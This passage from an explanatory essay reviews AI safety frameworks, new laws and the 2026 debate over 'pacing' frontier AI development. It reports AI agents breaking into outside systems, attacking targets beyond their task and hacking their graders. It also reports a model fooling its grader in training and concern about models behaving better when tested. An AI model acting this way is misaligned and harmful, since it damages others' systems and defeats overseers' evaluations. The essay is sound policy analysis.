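| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI compared the companies' policies with standard practice in other dangerous industries, such as setting a limit on acceptable risk in advance. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to grade companies on 35 indicators, including their research and published plans. Neither organization is neutral. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, has criticized the policies since 2023, and the Future of Life Institute organized the pause letter. Both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above the other companies but gave no company a good mark. In a later study, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks between 8 and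 35 per cent and calculated that a company that copied the best part of each would reach only 52 per cent.

These ratings came before Anthropic's rewrite and are weak evidence of whether companies keep their promises when unobserved. An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can find out more. In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was low but asked for deeper analysis, according to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. One of its concerns was that a model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic has also promised to pay for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review will not cover whether those procedures made anyone safer. Independent audits of Responsible Care worked similarly, and researchers found no measurable benefit.

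### What became law

Lawmakers used the companies' frameworks as a model. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

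The law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. A developer chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

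New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets the state order a company to stop training or releasing a model.

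The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Developers that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act binds all five companies, whether or not they signed the code.

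Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and to fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether these powers extend to training, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop training, but even the strictest of these laws clearly covers only the later stage, when a model is sold.

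### The five questions

AI development did not slow in any lasting way. The companies kept releasing much more capable models, and the training pauses they have linked to a safety framework lasted weeks.

The frameworks kept companies from doing some things they wanted to do. Anthropic could not sell Claude Opus 4 without classifiers that annoyed some customers, and OpenAI delayed work on Astra and limited access to its strongest abilities. No company is known to have abandoned a model because of its framework.

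Each company interprets and amends its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on risk, and the board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. California can fine a company that breaks its published framework, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to take a dangerous model off the market.

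The companies tightened the safeguards they had in use but weakened their promises about future models. Anthropic is the clearest example of both changes, since it kept ASL-3 and dropped its commitment to pause.

The companies weakened their promises mainly because they faced competition and had found that tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. No new evidence suggested that the danger had shrunk. When evidence of danger emerged in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security and monitoring within weeks.

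## AI in 2026: the call to pace development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who worked for AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, though he had not signed the 2023 pause letter.

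The employees asked for less than the signatories of 2023 had. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing AI in case that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes their main request, for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" here means that AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each would need a way to check that the others were slowing too.

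By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the same week Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, promoted models that anyone can download, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he wanted "personal superintelligence" to be broadly available. Neither was replying to the letter, but their plans would make pacing harder, because nobody can delay or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

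### Models that broke out of their tests

In the same month, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that September, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the "grader", the process that scored their work, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

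Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its own models had broken into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models.

The economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, about what Anthropic's 2023 policy called a catastrophe. His timetable is a guess, but the break-ins are much firmer evidence than anyone had in 2023 because they happened in real systems at several companies.

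They also gave outsiders a reason to doubt the companies' judgement. In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### What Amodei meant by pacing

In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress "will still seem fast".

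Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would help them, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did.

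He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Studying the 2023 models for this purpose would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. But in 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument about research is reasonable, and the break-ins support it, but it addresses only part of what the 2023 signatories wanted. They also wanted time to write shared safety rules, train auditors and set up regulators. That work didn't require more capable models, and it would have been useful to have it done by 2026.

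### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the meeting followed warnings from technology leaders that people might lose control of AI unless its development slowed down.

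The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

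None of these layers limits the pace of development. A company could improve its models twice as fast and still comply. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

The accord could still make AI safer if the auditors find faults and the board committees insist on fixing them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards an industry standard, though with open questions. But the audits are meant to check whether a company's own controls work as intended, much like the Responsible Care audits that had no measurable effect.

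Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, and OpenAI presented new products designed to make its AI more independent.

### From an essay to a draft law

On 30 November Amodei published a more specific proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. This is looser than Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, because it depends on what the company believes, and outsiders could not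 test whether that condition had been met.

He then listed five things that American law should include: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. None of the existing laws in California, New York or the European Union clearly covers training.

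Amodei also wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

Between the accord and the second essay, OpenAI had made its own proposal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to train models beyond a shared limit until they could monitor them better. The proposals differ most in how they would be enforced:

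| Text | What would slow | By how much | Who would decide | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Automated AI development, if necessary | No figure | Companies and countries together | Ways to check on one another, still to be developed |
| Amodei, September | Gains in model capabilities | Enough for safety work to keep up | Companies and governments | Reports by embedded evaluators |
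| White House accord, September | Nothing | No limit | Each company | None |
| Pachocki, November | Training beyond a shared limit | Until monitoring improves enough | Developers together | Developers' own promises |
| Amodei, November | Use of new models in AI research; models without adequate safeguards | 60 to 90 days at first; until safeguards improve | Government | Power to block training and release |

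### Evaluators with an employee's access

An embedded evaluator would have ongoing access to a company's systems and staff, could examine how it trains its models, and would report safety incidents, whereas an ordinary auditor sees what the company chooses to show. Amodei compares embedding evaluators to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things such evaluators could track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators could use these figures to detect a sudden acceleration before the company released a new product. Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organizations, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with some.

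*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, already shows what greater access can produce. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely state its main conclusions and had the right to disclose the removal.

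Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing them could have worked against pacing. But removing them leaves readers unable to judge how well the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The evidence matters because, under Anthropic's current RSP, a doubling in the speed of AI progress can be one of the conditions for a mandatory delay. METR's estimate was uncertain and covered only some kinds of task, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has reached that point.

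Access also doesn't give evaluators the authority to act on what they find. INPO's inspectors warned about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for more than two years before a regulator closed it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could be in the same position unless a government can act on the findings, which may be why Amodei's proposed law includes both access and authority.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

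In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Developers already use AI for some of this work. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what it does.

His proposed speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a government agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It could still use older models for that purpose, and the rule as worded would not stop it from selling the new model or using it for safety research.

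Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. If it must wait 90 days before using each model for this research, it can use its newest model for only the last 30 days before the next one arrives. A 14-day wait would leave 106 days. If the company starts finishing a model every 60 days, a 90-day wait keeps its research at least one model behind at all times. The same rule therefore has more effect as development gets faster.

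In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would gain. The median estimate is a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland calls these figures very uncertain. They are also based on a wait that applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

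Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

### The search for something to measure

A shared limit needs a number that different companies can measure the same way. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries measured chemicals in tonnes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and most general stage of its training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction.

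Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that models will gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI reports perplexity as a logarithm. If it uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, 0.7 means that the model is on average about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki did not know what the new abilities would be, and expected current ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable at the same time.

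Using this measure, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would have taken about four and a half years at the earlier rate but takes less than eight months at the later one.

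Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could cheat. For example, a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was.

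Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own results but argued that perplexity alone was not a good enough basis for a limit. It misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures:

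| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. A limit on perplexity could also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. One of Anthropic's models had learned to fool its grader during that stage of training. Anthropic proposed combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and said it would share data with OpenAI. Using several measures would give a fuller picture, but it would also give companies more room to argue about whether they have reached a limit.

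### Safety cases or a cap on computing power

Amodei's fifth principle is to block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. A developer would show this with a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough to train or use. If outside auditors or officials had to accept the safety case before the model could be trained or used, the rule would be close to what Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2023 and much stricter than the RSPs.

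Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Researchers don't yet know enough about assessing AI risks for an auditor to settle a dispute over a safety case, and a determined company could write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous model. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own work.

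An inspector could count computing power more easily than judge a safety case, but a cap on it would have to cover research as a whole, not only large training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders had assumed. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. Better methods therefore account for much of their capability, and a generous limit on each training run might stop very little.

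### Is a year or two enough?

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and colleagues think learning to do this will take many years, much longer than any lead American companies have over Chinese ones. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

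Amodei's own figures make his position harder to defend. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so slowing down by a year or two would usually use up the lead unless China slowed down too. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while trying to cooperate with it on safety. The restrictions could extend the lead, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate.

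If the United States paused and China refused to join, the United States would give up part of its lead for only a few months of safety research. Lifland accepts that risk because powerful AI that nobody can control could do permanent harm. The disagreement is partly about technical facts and partly about whether losing control of AI or losing the race to China would be worse.

Governments have shown little interest in either approach. All G20 members, including China, have endorsed a US-backed statement that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. Extending Amodei's waiting period would require a qualified agency.

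### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the delay was "very substantial" in such a close race.

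According to Lifland's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the new AI model can benefit from better methods when pretraining begins. Both men may be right, since a six-week delay could make a company fall behind its competitors and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

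One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Charts that Anthropic published four days later show an unreleased model from November that is markedly more capable than its best public one. This is only weak evidence for the reader's suspicion, because a large developer nearly always has an unfinished model. Another reader separately pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Embedded evaluators could check what the delay had changed.

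Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Having more investors to satisfy gives the company a stronger reason to keep growing, so the delay is a somewhat more convincing sign of good faith.

### Who gains from slower progress

Critics often accuse companies that ask for regulation of wanting to keep rivals out. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. The suspicion is fair, because a market leader can gain from rules that are expensive for smaller companies to follow, and requirements for testing and embedded evaluators would probably be expensive. DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

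The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because a company with the strongest model loses much more than a weaker rival by not using its model for research. Amodei also wants courts to be able to hold companies liable even if they followed the rules, which a company seeking only protection would have little reason to request.

### Absorption, or its reverse?

In most of the earlier cases, outsiders asked for a halt and the owners of the technology offered rules for continuing. In 2026, some of the owners asked for limits on themselves, as biologists had done in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA experiments.

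The White House accord is a clear example of absorption. The employees had asked for an international effort to make slowing down possible, and Amodei had asked for limits on the rate of progress. The government and companies responded with audits inside each company, which address the concern about safety but do not limit the pace of development.

Amodei's November proposals differ because they include a waiting period and a power to block training, which would slow development at least a little. For people who wanted a pause, they would be a compromise. So far they are only proposals. If Congress adopted the audits without the waiting period or the blocking power, the demand to slow AI would again become a policy for managing its growth, this time in law.

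The word "pacing" could make it easier for calls to slow AI to become policies for managing its growth. It lets people who want a delay of weeks and people who want a delay of many years support the same campaign, as "sustainable" did for supporters and critics of growth. Amodei has reduced the ambiguity by stating his speed limit as a specific number of days.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had started using embedded evaluators, delayed pretraining and promised to try a 14-day wait. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published how well their models predict text, information that companies normally keep secret. The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The longer waiting period, the shared limits, the government's power to block models and any agreement with China to slow down were still proposals.

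### The five questions

AI development got faster during the year. OpenAI's models improved at predicting text about seven times as fast as before, and METR's staff thought Anthropic's progress on some tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November are too recent to show any effect.

Anthropic delayed a model it wanted to train, although Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision rather than one a rule required. The White House accord is not known to have stopped anything.

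Each company can abandon its voluntary measures, and Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's report. Only Amodei's proposed law would let a government stop a company from training a model.

The proposals became stricter between July and November, moving from a request for tools to a waiting period of a stated length. The accord added promises about audits but did not limit development.

New evidence about the risk was the main reason for the change. Amodei cited the break-ins and AI's growing role in building AI, and both became much clearer in the summer of 2026. Competition explains why he wants the limits to apply to everyone, and probably also why Anthropic's own delay was only weeks long.
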